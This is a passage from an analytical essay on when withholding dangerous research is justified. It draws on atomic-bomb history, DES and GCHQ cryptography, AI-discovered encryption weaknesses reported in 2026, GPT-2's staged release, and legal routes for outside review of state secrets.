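Understanding that a bomb could be built required no technical preparation. Before anyone had built one, a government did not know whether a bomb would take years or decades, or whether its money would produce one at all. Ord compares this position to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the winner gets the prize. Knowing that a bomb was feasible removed much of that risk. The Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942 and again immediately after Hiroshima. By using the bomb, the United States unavoidably revealed one of its most important secrets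 to everyone. Secrecy had already revealed part of it, since Soviet scientists inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb when prominent physicists' names disappeared from the journals.

### What nine scientists in Philadelphia worked out

*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania set out in the autumn of 1945 to show how much outsiders could work out about what was still secret about the atomic bomb. The physicist William Stephens led the group of five faculty members and four graduate students. They had worked on radar during the war and had no connection with the Manhattan Project, so they were under no obligation to keep its secrets. Each gave a seminar on a subject in which none of them was an expert, such as plutonium chemistry or reactor operation.

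They used prewar physics literature, including Niels Bohr and John Wheeler's 1939 theory of fission, and Smyth's official account of the project, which the government had released three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Smyth had mentioned the gun method, said very little about plutonium chemistry and left out implosion. The group extrapolated from these sources. In his seminar on the bomb, Park Miller explained how to calculate the critical mass, the amount of material needed for an explosion, and described two ways of assembling it, which were the gun method and compressing a core of uranium-235 "by means of a spherically symmetrical implosion".

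This was a simplified description of how the Nagasaki bomb worked. The government kept implosion secret until 1951, and people inside the programme avoided even the word. When the group turned its notes into a book and sent it to the War Department for comment, an official accused the members of having seen secret reports. Stephens replied that their figure for plutonium production came from Bohr, whom The New York Times had quoted, and that "implosion" was in Webster's dictionary.

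Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, saw that the government could not ask for specific cuts without revealing which guesses were right. He recommended saying nothing about the manuscript. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, insisted on removing the section on bomb design, and the authors agreed. The book appeared in late 1948, when most of its contents were out of date, and apparently nobody reviewed it.

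William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of the bomb on the Hiroshima flight, suspected that the group had tested its guesses on Los Alamos veterans and watched how they reacted. Wellerstein reports this suspicion but no evidence for it. Even if Parsons was wrong, the group had a good deal of help that a physicist in 1940 lacked. Its members knew that the bomb worked, and Smyth had told them which lines of research had succeeded.

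They also stopped well short of a weapon, and none of the nine had any plutonium. The sentence about implosion took them one seminar, while the explosives, the timing and the device at the centre that starts the reaction had taken Los Alamos much of the war. The episode and Howard Morland's 1979 hydrogen-bomb article for *The Progressive* are therefore good evidence that a general idea is hard to keep secret once people know it works. The episode is much weaker evidence about engineering details, which the group did not try to reproduce.

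### Why a mathematical attack needs so little else

Someone who wants to break a code doesn't need a uranium enrichment plant like the one at Oak Ridge. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may see. Computing the public key from the private one is easy, but computing the private key from the public one should take too long to be practical for any attacker. In elliptic-curve cryptography, for example, the private key is a number, and the public key is the point reached by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself that many times. For the common 256-bit curves, the best published method for an ordinary computer needs roughly 2 to the power of 128 steps to recover the private key, far more than all the world's computers could perform together.

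Nobody has proved that an attack must take so long. Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that cryptographers can often prove that an efficient attack on a scheme would solve a particular mathematical problem, but how hard that problem is remains an open question. If a mathematician finds a good enough shortcut, nearly all the danger lies in the idea, because the attack is then a program that runs on hardware anyone can rent, and the victim has already published the public key.

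How much danger lies in a cryptographic idea alone depends on how large a shortcut it gives an attacker. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The model did the research for it in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other sped up an existing attack on a version of the cipher AES-128 that has seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten.

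The HAWK result is closer than the AES result to something a criminal could use. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone who receives the code can check that it recovers keys and forges signatures. The AES result is a subtler improvement that experts have to verify by studying the mathematics. Anthropic published both because neither affected any system in use.

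Defenders can also replace a weak algorithm with a stronger one, an option nobody had against the atomic bomb. Keeping an attack secret protects them until they do, and there is much less to protect afterwards. This gives cryptographic secrecy a natural end date, which MIRI's policy lacked. However, replacing the algorithm doesn't protect encrypted messages that an adversary has already copied and can decrypt after learning of the attack.

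### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

In December 2026 two AI companies faced this problem in systems that people were using. On December 5 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in part of the encryption that internet users depend on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

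The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. The statement does not specify whether both companies found the same weakness, but it advises users to move quickly to the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems in several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

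*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two US civilian cybersecurity offices said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call the same day.

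The clearest confirmation from outside the United States came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told journalists on December 3 that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse said that it concerned algorithms now in use and that criminals were not expected to be able to exploit it. That might mean the attack needs a great deal of computing power, or only that criminals are unlikely to learn the method. The agency had heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so this confirmation comes from a second government, not from researchers who can publish their reasons.

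The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptographic standards, said on December 3 that it had assessed research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in the post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks this refers to a paper that Anthropic had published on November 30 about the mathematics behind those standards. If so, the statement adds little about the withheld findings. Outside cryptographers read the published paper and judged it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. They cannot assess the withheld findings, and Soghoian understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

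Other experts tried to work out the secret from the warning. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, noticed that the NSA wanted operators to look for 256-bit elliptic curves but would tolerate larger curves and the older RSA system for a while. He concluded that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst was less sure what the same list implied, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already preferred the larger curves and RSA with long keys. According to Soghoian, the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that one of the 256-bit curves, P-256, was broken. According to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts on December 3 still saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

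If Valsorda is right, the warning gave rivals a valuable hint about where to look, much as the missing names in the physics journals did. It also revealed that there was something to find. The agencies could hardly have avoided this, since people will not replace their encryption years early without being told something is wrong.

Withholding the mathematics was not enough either, because a model that has found a weakness once may find it again for someone else. Anthropic and OpenAI also tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency is considering rules that would limit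 what commercial users can do with such models, require clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first.

### Ideas, code, weights and computing power

The cryptographic case involved both an idea and the trained model that produced it. A developer needs four things to build a powerful AI system, and they spread in different ways.

An idea, such as a new way to train a model, may be simple enough to explain in a conversation. Code implements the idea and records many small choices that may have taken its developers months of experiments to get right. Someone who has only the idea must repeat much of that work, as the Philadelphia group would have had to with implosion.

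Computing power, or compute, is AI's closest equivalent to the uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge. It comes from large numbers of specialised chips, which are expensive and which nobody can copy from a description. A government can count the chips and restrict their sale.

Trained model weights have no nuclear equivalent. A company may spend enormous sums on compute to produce them, but the result is a file. A thief who copies it gets the product of all that spending while the owner keeps the original, whereas stolen enriched uranium is gone from the owner's stock. Running the model still takes chips, but far fewer than training it did.

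People in AI guard more than ideas. Companies that sell access to their models guard the weights and often the code. MIRI and Conjecture concentrated on ideas and code partly because neither had a large stock of chips or a leading model to protect. Whether that focus was worthwhile depends on how much of AI's progress comes from ideas, not counting ideas that save no compute, such as MIRI's example of interval arithmetic.

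*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, estimates the contribution of better algorithms to progress in language models. It compares more than 200 results from models of 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly five to fourteen months. Better algorithms therefore mattered a great deal, but growth in the compute that developers used contributed more to the improvement.

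In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the ideas behind this progress. The earlier estimate implied that efficiency had improved about 22,000-fold. When they removed important innovations one by one from small models, they could explain less than a factor of ten. Most of the gain they could account for came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so it is far larger in a huge training run than in a small one. AI resembles the bomb more than a list of inventions might suggest, because the most valuable idea of the period was valuable mainly to people who could also afford huge training runs.

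Rivals can catch up quickly even when a company keeps its method secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, but did not publish the training method. The release still showed rivals that the approach worked. In January 2025, about four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many of the same tests, and published its weights and a description of its method. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models with downloadable weights were on average about three months behind the best models overall.

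These figures measure how soon someone else reaches the same performance. They are only a rough guide to how soon someone rediscovers a particular idea, since a rival may match the performance by a different method or by training its own model on the leader's answers. An idea that nobody is looking for could also stay secret much longer than one that every laboratory is pursuing.

### A method that halves the compute

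Suppose a researcher discovers a method that halves the compute needed to train any system, and withholds it for six months. Conjecture told its employees to presume that this kind of result is hazardous. A system that costs $100 million to train with published methods would cost $50 million with the new one. If other improvements continue at the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, the cost without the secret method will fall to about $59 million by the end of the six months. The budgets in this table are invented.

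| | Budget | If the researcher publishes at once | If the researcher waits six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich laboratory | $1 billion | Trains the system for $50 million, or one that would have cost $2 billion | Trains the system for $100 million, or one that costs $1 billion |
| Poor laboratory | $60 million | Trains the system immediately | Cannot afford the system until about the sixth month |
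| Safety group | $1 million | Cannot train the system, but runs small experiments at half the cost | Cannot train the system, and runs half as many small experiments |

The rich laboratory can build the $100 million system with or without the method, so withholding it costs the laboratory $50 million. The loss is greater if the laboratory wants to build the largest system possible but can't buy more chips, because without the method its compute can achieve only half as much. But it also has many researchers looking for such savings and able to test them at scale. If one of them finds the method in the second month, the remaining four months of secrecy affect only its competitors.

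The delay lasts nearly the full six months for the poor laboratory. That may be a benefit if the laboratory is careless, but it also leaves the rich laboratory with less competition.

The safety group was never going to train the system, but it loses experiments, and comparing two ways of making a model safer takes at least two training runs. It may also suffer a loss that isn't in the table. If the rich laboratory rediscovers the method and uses it secretly, the safety group will be studying models it trained the old way, and may miss problems that come with the new one. The researcher could avoid some of this by telling the safety group in confidence, as Conjecture's "private" level allows, but then more people could leak the method.

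If the method instead resembled the transformer, its savings would grow with scale. It might save almost nothing in the safety group's experiments, half the compute in a $100 million run and three-quarters in a $1 billion run. Withholding it would then hurt the rich laboratory most, which is what many AI safety researchers would want, and the safety group would lose very little. The case for withholding a method is therefore strongest when its advantage grows with scale and the largest laboratories are unlikely to find it soon. A researcher at a small organisation would struggle to establish either point, because measuring the savings in a $1 billion run requires a run of nearly that size, and the laboratories that can afford one do not publish everything they are working on.

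## Whether hindsight has shown secrecy to be right

A researcher who withholds a method has to guess who would use it and how soon someone else will find it. Historians can sometimes check these guesses decades later. A decision to withhold something has hindsight vindication if later evidence shows that it was right when it was made.

A good outcome alone does not show that secrecy was right. Germany never built an atomic bomb, but the physicists' silence deserves credit for that only if publication would have helped Germany build one. Secrecy can also be the right decision even if it makes no difference, just as it can be right to insure a house that never burns down.

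To judge whether secrecy was right in a particular case, historians need a record of what people withheld, an end to the secrecy, and evidence of what others would have done with the information. Without a record, nobody can tell a dangerous result from a worthless one. The fission papers of 1940 and 1941 meet the first two conditions unusually well, because the Physical Review kept the manuscripts and the government wanted to release them. In a 1946 statement quoted by APS News, the Army said that "nearly everyone will agree that there is much that can be disclosed".

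The third condition is the hardest to meet, and historians of the bomb can meet it only because Germany lost the war. The US Army's Alsos mission seized about 400 secret German reports. British intelligence also bugged Farm Hall, the country house where it interned ten leading German scientists, and released the transcripts in 1992. Someone who withholds an idea about AI can't expect to read a rival's files this way.

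### What the carbon figure would have changed

The best-known claim that secrecy proved right concerns the measurement of carbon's neutron absorption that Fermi withheld at Pegram's request in 1940. Weart suggests that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to work in a reactor. They turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that also slows neutrons, and never obtained enough of it. Weart reasons that they might have gone back to carbon if they had read the American figure.

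Historians have since re-examined the German experiment. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured how far neutrons travelled through a sphere of the purest graphite that Germany made in quantity. This gave them the combined absorption of the carbon and its impurities. To find the carbon's share, they burned some graphite, measured the absorption of the ash and subtracted it. They did not know that much of the boron in graphite escapes as a gas when the graphite burns, so Bothe attributed the missing boron's absorption to the carbon. One boron atom absorbs about as many neutrons as 200,000 carbon atoms, so the seven boron atoms per million in this graphite more than doubled its absorption.

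The table gives the main figures in millibarns, a unit for how readily an atom absorbs a neutron. They come from *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024), which recalculates the wartime results with modern data.

| Source of the figure | Material | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Werner Heisenberg's prediction, 1939 | Pure carbon | 3.0 |
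| Anderson and Fermi, April 1940 (withheld) | Pure carbon | 3.0 |
| Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | Pure carbon | 7.5, give or take 1 |
| Chicago, 1942 | Pure carbon | 4.9 |
| Modern simulation | Pure carbon | 3.15 |
| Modern simulation | Bothe's graphite | 7.7 |
| Karl-Heinz Höcker's limit for a working reactor, 1940 | Any carbon moderator | 7.8 |

The Germans would have learned from the American figure that pure carbon was suitable, as Heisenberg had already predicted, but they would still have had to obtain it. In April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment, Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen found the boron contamination. Bothe apparently never learned of this directly, perhaps partly because the German army circulated reports on a need-to-know basis. Secrecy within the German programme may therefore have done more to preserve the mistake than American secrecy did.

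The German army did learn about the boron. Its February 1942 review of the project acknowledged the impurity but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. The captured reports contradict Ord's claim that the Germans never worked out their error about graphite. Park and colleagues argue that the army's decision was sensible. The best graphite was made from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and Germany's imports of it from America had stopped in January 1940. Coke of every kind was scarce, and the steel industry needed it.

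The Americans came close to giving up on graphite too. In January 1941, within two weeks of Bothe's measurement, Fermi burned a sample and was puzzled that the ash absorbed so few neutrons. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping, but a physicist at National Carbon, a graphite maker that had measured the impurities in the same material, thought this unlikely. In the winter of 1941–42, the programme's physicists learned of an unusually pure coke from a Pennsylvania refinery. This coke, and hotter furnaces that drove off other impurities, saved the programme. Park and colleagues think that Fermi's figure of April 1940 was nearly right "almost certainly by mistake", because he had measured ordinary commercial graphite and should have found more absorption. If the Germans had trusted his figure, they might have wasted time and material on a graphite reactor that needed to be impractically large.

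Publication in the spring of 1940 might still have prompted a search for better graphite before German shortages grew worse. In 1947 a Siemens manager told Heisenberg that the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer material in 1940. But Park and colleagues suspect the manager was thinking of purification by heat, which does not remove boron.

Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, also conclude that heavy water was the right choice for Germany, which had captured the world's only large heavy-water plant when it occupied Norway. Their chronology is confused, since they date the army's choice to May 1940 but attribute it to Bothe's experiment of the following January. This doesn't affect their larger finding that Germany never started a bomb project. They find that German scientists were studying nuclear power and that none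 of them worked out how a bomb would function.

In March 1940, two physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a small mass of nearly pure uranium-235 would explode. They sent the British government a secret memorandum instead of publishing. If Popp and colleagues are right about what Germany lacked, this memorandum was probably a more important secret than the carbon figure. Even so, Popp and colleagues think Germany could not have made a uranium bomb during the war, and could have made a few plutonium bombs only if it had begun a large, coordinated effort by about mid-1940.

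Withholding the carbon figure also had a drawback that its defenders seldom mention. It probably kept useful information from a future ally, while the enemy could have done little with it. British physicists had made their own mistake about graphite, and they favoured heavy water, following the French refugees who joined them. The Americans corrected them only later.

Pegram's decision was still a sensible precaution, because in 1940 he could not have known about German coke supplies, and keeping one number out of a journal did little harm. But the decision is no longer good evidence that secrecy changed the war.

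### What rivals overlooked and what they noticed

A second way to estimate the effect of withholding a result is to look at similar results that were published. The Soviet paper on graphite appeared in 1940 in the Physical Review, the journal Szilard was trying to keep such results out of, and according to Ord, rivals overlooked it. This makes it less likely that publishing Fermi's figure would have transformed their programmes, although they might have paid more attention to Fermi because he was much better known.

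Ord thinks rivals also overlooked the Berkeley letter on neptunium, but Popp and colleagues show that at least one German did not. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg's, had been considering neptunium as a bomb material. He read the letter, the most sensitive American paper of 1940, within weeks of its publication and learned that neptunium soon decays into a much longer-lived element, now called plutonium. But the German army did nothing with the idea. The technical part of its 1942 review, which drew on 140 secret reports, describes no work on plutonium, and only an appendix mentions von Weizsäcker's suggestion. Soviet physicists benefited from the letter three years after its publication, once spies had told them why plutonium mattered.

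Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover the spontaneous fission of uranium, was one of the Soviet scientists who inferred a secret project from the silence of American journals. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet project, according to a 1995 article in The New York Review of Books that draws on David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb.

It is less clear that this inference harmed the United States. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter. By then Soviet intelligence also had information about German research and a British government report, almost certainly from the spy John Cairncross, that said a bomb was feasible, so Stalin might well have acted without the letter.

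Deleting a published sentence can reveal more than withholding a paper. The first release of Smyth's official history mentioned that a reactor can "poison" itself, because some products of fission absorb the neutrons that keep it running. The government removed the sentence from the next edition. According to Ord, Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, and the deletion drew their attention to the problem.

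Germany may have made the opposite mistake. Its scientists published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war. Peierls read the German journals from the first few years of the war and concluded that there was no crash programme, since the people it would have needed were busy with other things. A German paper on uranium that appeared in 1944 suggested that the Germans were far behind, but Robert Oppenheimer warned that it might be a deliberate deception.

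### The Data Encryption Standard

Cryptographers can judge in hindsight whether secrecy was right more easily than historians of the bomb can, because anyone can attack a published cipher. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked for a cipher that businesses and civilian agencies could use to protect unclassified data. IBM submitted one, the National Security Agency (NSA) advised on it, and in 1977 the bureau adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

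The algorithm was published without the reasons for its design. At its centre are eight tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The S-boxes had changed during development, and neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how they had chosen the final ones. Many academics suspected that the NSA had built in a hidden weakness that only it could exploit. A Senate committee looked into this in 1978 and found that the agency had helped indirectly with the S-boxes but had not tampered with the design. Sceptics could not check this finding because the evidence was classified.

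In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a general attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes as it passes through the cipher. Changes that are more common than they should be reveal information about the key. The method defeated several other ciphers, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. The attack on the full cipher, published in 1992, needed about 2^47 chosen messages, far too many to be practical. When Biham and Shamir replaced the S-boxes with random ones, the cipher became much weaker.

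Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained why in 1994. The IBM team knew about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the company kept its design criteria secret, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers and taken away an advantage the United States had over other countries.

So IBM was in fact keeping a secret, and the S-boxes made DES stronger. The case meets all three conditions for judging it, because Coppersmith described what IBM had withheld, the secrecy had ended, and Biham and Shamir had shown what outsiders would do with the method. Because of the secrecy, the United States had about 16 years when it could use the attack against foreign ciphers, though how often it did so is not public.

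The secrecy behind that advantage also made some users of encryption less safe, because designers who didn't know about differential cryptanalysis went on producing ciphers that were vulnerable to it. One was FEAL, which the Japanese telephone company NTT published in 1987 and which Biham and Shamir broke. Whether the NSA was right therefore depends partly on whether its duty was only to the United States government or also to the public that used encryption.

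The critics were wrong about the S-boxes but right that the key was too short. DES used a 56-bit key, which has roughly 72 quadrillion possible values, few enough for an attacker to try them all. According to an internal history that the NSA later declassified, the agency had wanted only 48 bits and compromised with IBM on 56. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about half a day on average. Government officials disputed the estimate. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

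DES's key length was public from the beginning, so outsiders could correctly analyse the danger before DES was in wide use. They could not do the same for the S-boxes, and for more than a decade they put much effort into pursuing a false suspicion.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's counterpart to the NSA, kept an even more important discovery secret. Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which was expensive and risky to deliver. In 1970 James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, showed that sharing a key beforehand was unnecessary in principle, but he couldn't find a practical method. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

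Outside researchers soon made the same discoveries independently. Diffie and Hellman published the general idea in 1976, with a method essentially the same as Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised the system now called RSA, which is nearly identical to Cocks's. GCHQ said nothing until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

Outside researchers took about six years to rediscover Ellis's idea independently and between three and four to rediscover Cocks's method, which is an unusually direct measure of how long rediscovery can take. This is only one case, and those researchers were few and had little support, which probably lengthened the delay.

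It is harder to say whether GCHQ was right. Publishing in 1973 might have brought secure electronic commerce a few years sooner, but it would also have helped foreign governments and criminals hide their messages from GCHQ. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the delay was good, because they weigh commerce and intelligence differently. After 1977 there was little left to protect, and the last twenty years of silence mainly deprived three people of credit.

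### The report that the Supreme Court did not read

Declassification can also discredit a claim of danger. In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the official accident report. The Air Force refused, saying that releasing it would seriously hamper national security.

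The trial judge offered to read the report in private. The government would not allow this either, so the judge ruled for the widows. In United States v. Reynolds (1953), the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three, without looking at the report. It held that the government may withhold evidence if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets, and that judges should not always insist on examining the evidence. The widows settled for less than the trial court had awarded them. The ruling became the basis for the state secrets privilege, which the government still uses to keep evidence out of court.

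The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found it through the internet. According to the report, the Air Force had not fitted heat shields meant to prevent engine fires, and nobody had properly briefed the civilians on how to escape. These facts would have helped the widows' case. The report did not explain how the secret equipment worked.

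The families asked the courts to reopen the case, alleging fraud. A federal appeals court refused in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force might have meant that details about the B-29 and its mission were sensitive, even if the report didn't describe the equipment. This is possible, since small facts about a bomber could have interested the Soviet Union in 1948. But most readers of the 1953 decision would have understood the government to be making a much stronger claim, and it could have protected such details by deleting them. The widows could not have made this argument at the time.

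### How memorable cases distort the odds

The carbon figure, DES and Reynolds are all famous cases, so they are a poor guide to how often secrecy is right. Suppose that AI safety researchers withhold 100 ideas over ten years and are right to withhold only ten of them. People like to talk about a danger they helped to avert, so assume that 80 per cent of the good decisions become well known. Mistakes are embarrassing or forgotten, and many may resemble the "secret" ideas that Millidge later found in old papers, so assume that only 10 per cent of the mistakes become well known.

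A newcomer to the field will hear of eight good decisions to withhold and nine mistaken ones, and will conclude that withholding is right 47 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

In general, let r be the true share of good decisions, s the chance that people hear about a good one, and m the chance that they hear about a mistake. The share that appears to be good is then

rs / (rs + (1 − r)m).

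This equals r only if s and m are the same. Here it is 0.08 divided by 0.17.

The error can change whether people withhold ideas. Suppose that withholding a dangerous idea gains four units, while withholding a harmless one loses one unit through missed criticism and wasted work. If one idea in ten is dangerous, withholding every idea loses half a unit per idea on average. Someone who believes that 47 per cent are dangerous will expect the same policy to gain about 1.35 units per idea.

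Government secrecy may produce the opposite error, because officials release harmless files sooner than dangerous ones. Suppose they declassify only 10 per cent of the secrets they were right to keep, and half of those they kept needlessly. From the same 100 cases, the public will see one justified secret and 45 unjustified ones, and will think that secrecy is justified in about 2 per cent of cases. Reynolds comes from this kind of sample, so it shows that the highest court can accept a sweeping claim of danger from officials, but it can't show how often this happens.

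A complete list avoids both errors. Tate's 1946 list of 18 papers for publication comes close, since it includes minor measurements as well as the discovery of plutonium. A historian who went through all 18 could estimate how often the physicists' censorship mattered, instead of relying on the two or three best-known papers.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is one of the few AI cases complete enough to judge. In February OpenAI published a paper on the model and released its smallest version. It withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion weights, along with the training data and code. It released larger versions in May and August and the largest in November.

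Others could work out most of what they needed from the paper. In June Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later chief executive of Conjecture, announced a copy of the largest model and planned to release it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, Leahy decided not to, partly to support the idea that researchers should be able to slow down together. The copy also proved weaker than the original. In August two recent Brown University graduates released their own version, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to reproduce.

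When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Readers surveyed by Cornell researchers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest model. The full model did not lead to the flood of machine-written fake news that OpenAI had warned about.

This counts against the original alarm, but it doesn't prove that delaying GPT-2's release was a mistake. OpenAI had said that it was unsure how people would use the model, and the delay gave researchers nine months to study its output and build tools for detecting it. The company also wanted to practise cautious release before it had a model that needed it. People did later use much more capable models to write propaganda and spam, so the kind of harm OpenAI feared was real. But such practice can be worthwhile even if the model withheld is harmless,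 so its success is not evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous.

### What would vindicate MIRI

So far, MIRI's unpublished research meets none of the conditions that GPT-2 meets. MIRI has no public list of what it withheld, the secrecy has no end date, and nobody outside the institute can tell what others would have done with the results.

In 2018 MIRI described the general character of its search for new foundations for AI. Its researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and were not trying to beat existing methods on speed or cost. Publishing the results would therefore probably not have helped a company train a more powerful system that year. But MIRI feared the ideas that might follow five or ten years later, which for its 2018 results means between 2023 and 2028.

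Most of the progress in AI since then has come from training ever larger neural networks with the standard methods that MIRI hoped to replace. The withheld ideas were evidently not necessary for that progress, but they might still have made it faster. If nobody else has found what MIRI hid, the world would look the same whether it was dangerous or useless.

A rediscovery could provide evidence. If another group independently published one of MIRI's ideas and developers then used it to train systems more cheaply, MIRI could produce its dated notes to show how long it had kept the idea secret. The notes would need to be specific, because vague notes can seem to anticipate almost any idea. MIRI could also release old results and let machine-learning researchers test them. But if it released only those it now considered safe, readers might wrongly conclude that the rest were harmless too.

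An organisation could make it easier to judge later whether secrecy was right by recording a prediction whenever it withholds something, stating who could use the result, what they would do with it, and by what date it should be safe to publish. Few ideas about AI have as clear an end date for secrecy as the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026. But a researcher who expects an idea to speed up training within five years can write that down, and publish both the idea and the prediction if that hasn't happened by then.

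## Whether outsiders can check a claim of danger

A dated prediction may help historians, but it doesn't help someone who doubts today that an idea is dangerous and isn't allowed to see it. American law gives that person several ways to have someone else examine a state secret, though most are slow. AI safety has very few such ways, although in 2026 one AI company let outside evaluators read material it withheld from the public.

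### Who else may read a state secret

Anyone can sue for a government record under the Freedom of Information Act. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that judges in these cases could not question a classification. Congress changed the law the next year, over President Ford's veto, so that a judge can read the document in private and decide whether it meets the rules for secrecy. Judges still seldom order a release. The legislators who drafted the change wanted judges to give substantial weight to the agency's sworn explanation, and many judges doubt they know enough to contradict it. The Supreme Court had shown the Air Force the same deference in Reynolds.

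Judges have more leverage in criminal trials than in civil suits over records, where an agency can refuse disclosure without putting a conviction at risk. Under a 1980 statute, a judge may decide that a criminal defendant needs classified evidence. If the government will neither disclose it nor provide an adequate substitute, the judge can dismiss the charges, so the government has to choose between keeping the secret and seeking the conviction.

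The intelligence committees of the House and Senate can question officials about secret programmes and cut their budgets, but members may not repeat what they learn. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that the government was interpreting the Patriot Act, an antiterrorism law, in a way that would alarm the public, but they could not say what the interpretation was. Two years later the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked a court order that revealed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. A special court had approved the programme in secret, after hearing only the government's side. Judges and legislators had both examined the programme, but citizens could not because they did not know it existed.

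Inspectors general work inside an agency, can read most of its secrets, and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. A 2010 law required them to evaluate how well their agencies classified information. They can report that an official broke the rules, but they cannot declassify anything. The President can also dismiss them, and Donald Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025.

The government also gives some outside scientists clearances and asks for their opinion. The best-known group is JASON, a group of mostly academics that has advised the government since 1960. In 2006 JASON reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on how long the plutonium cores of nuclear warheads last. It concluded that most types would last at least a century, far longer than officials had assumed, which weakened the argument for a large new factory to make replacements. The public could read this conclusion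 in an unclassified summary but could not see the data behind it. Cleared outsiders can also vouch for a secret design, as five cryptographers did in 1993 for the cipher in the government's Clipper chip. In both cases the government chose the question and decided how much of the answer to release.

### How often appeals succeed

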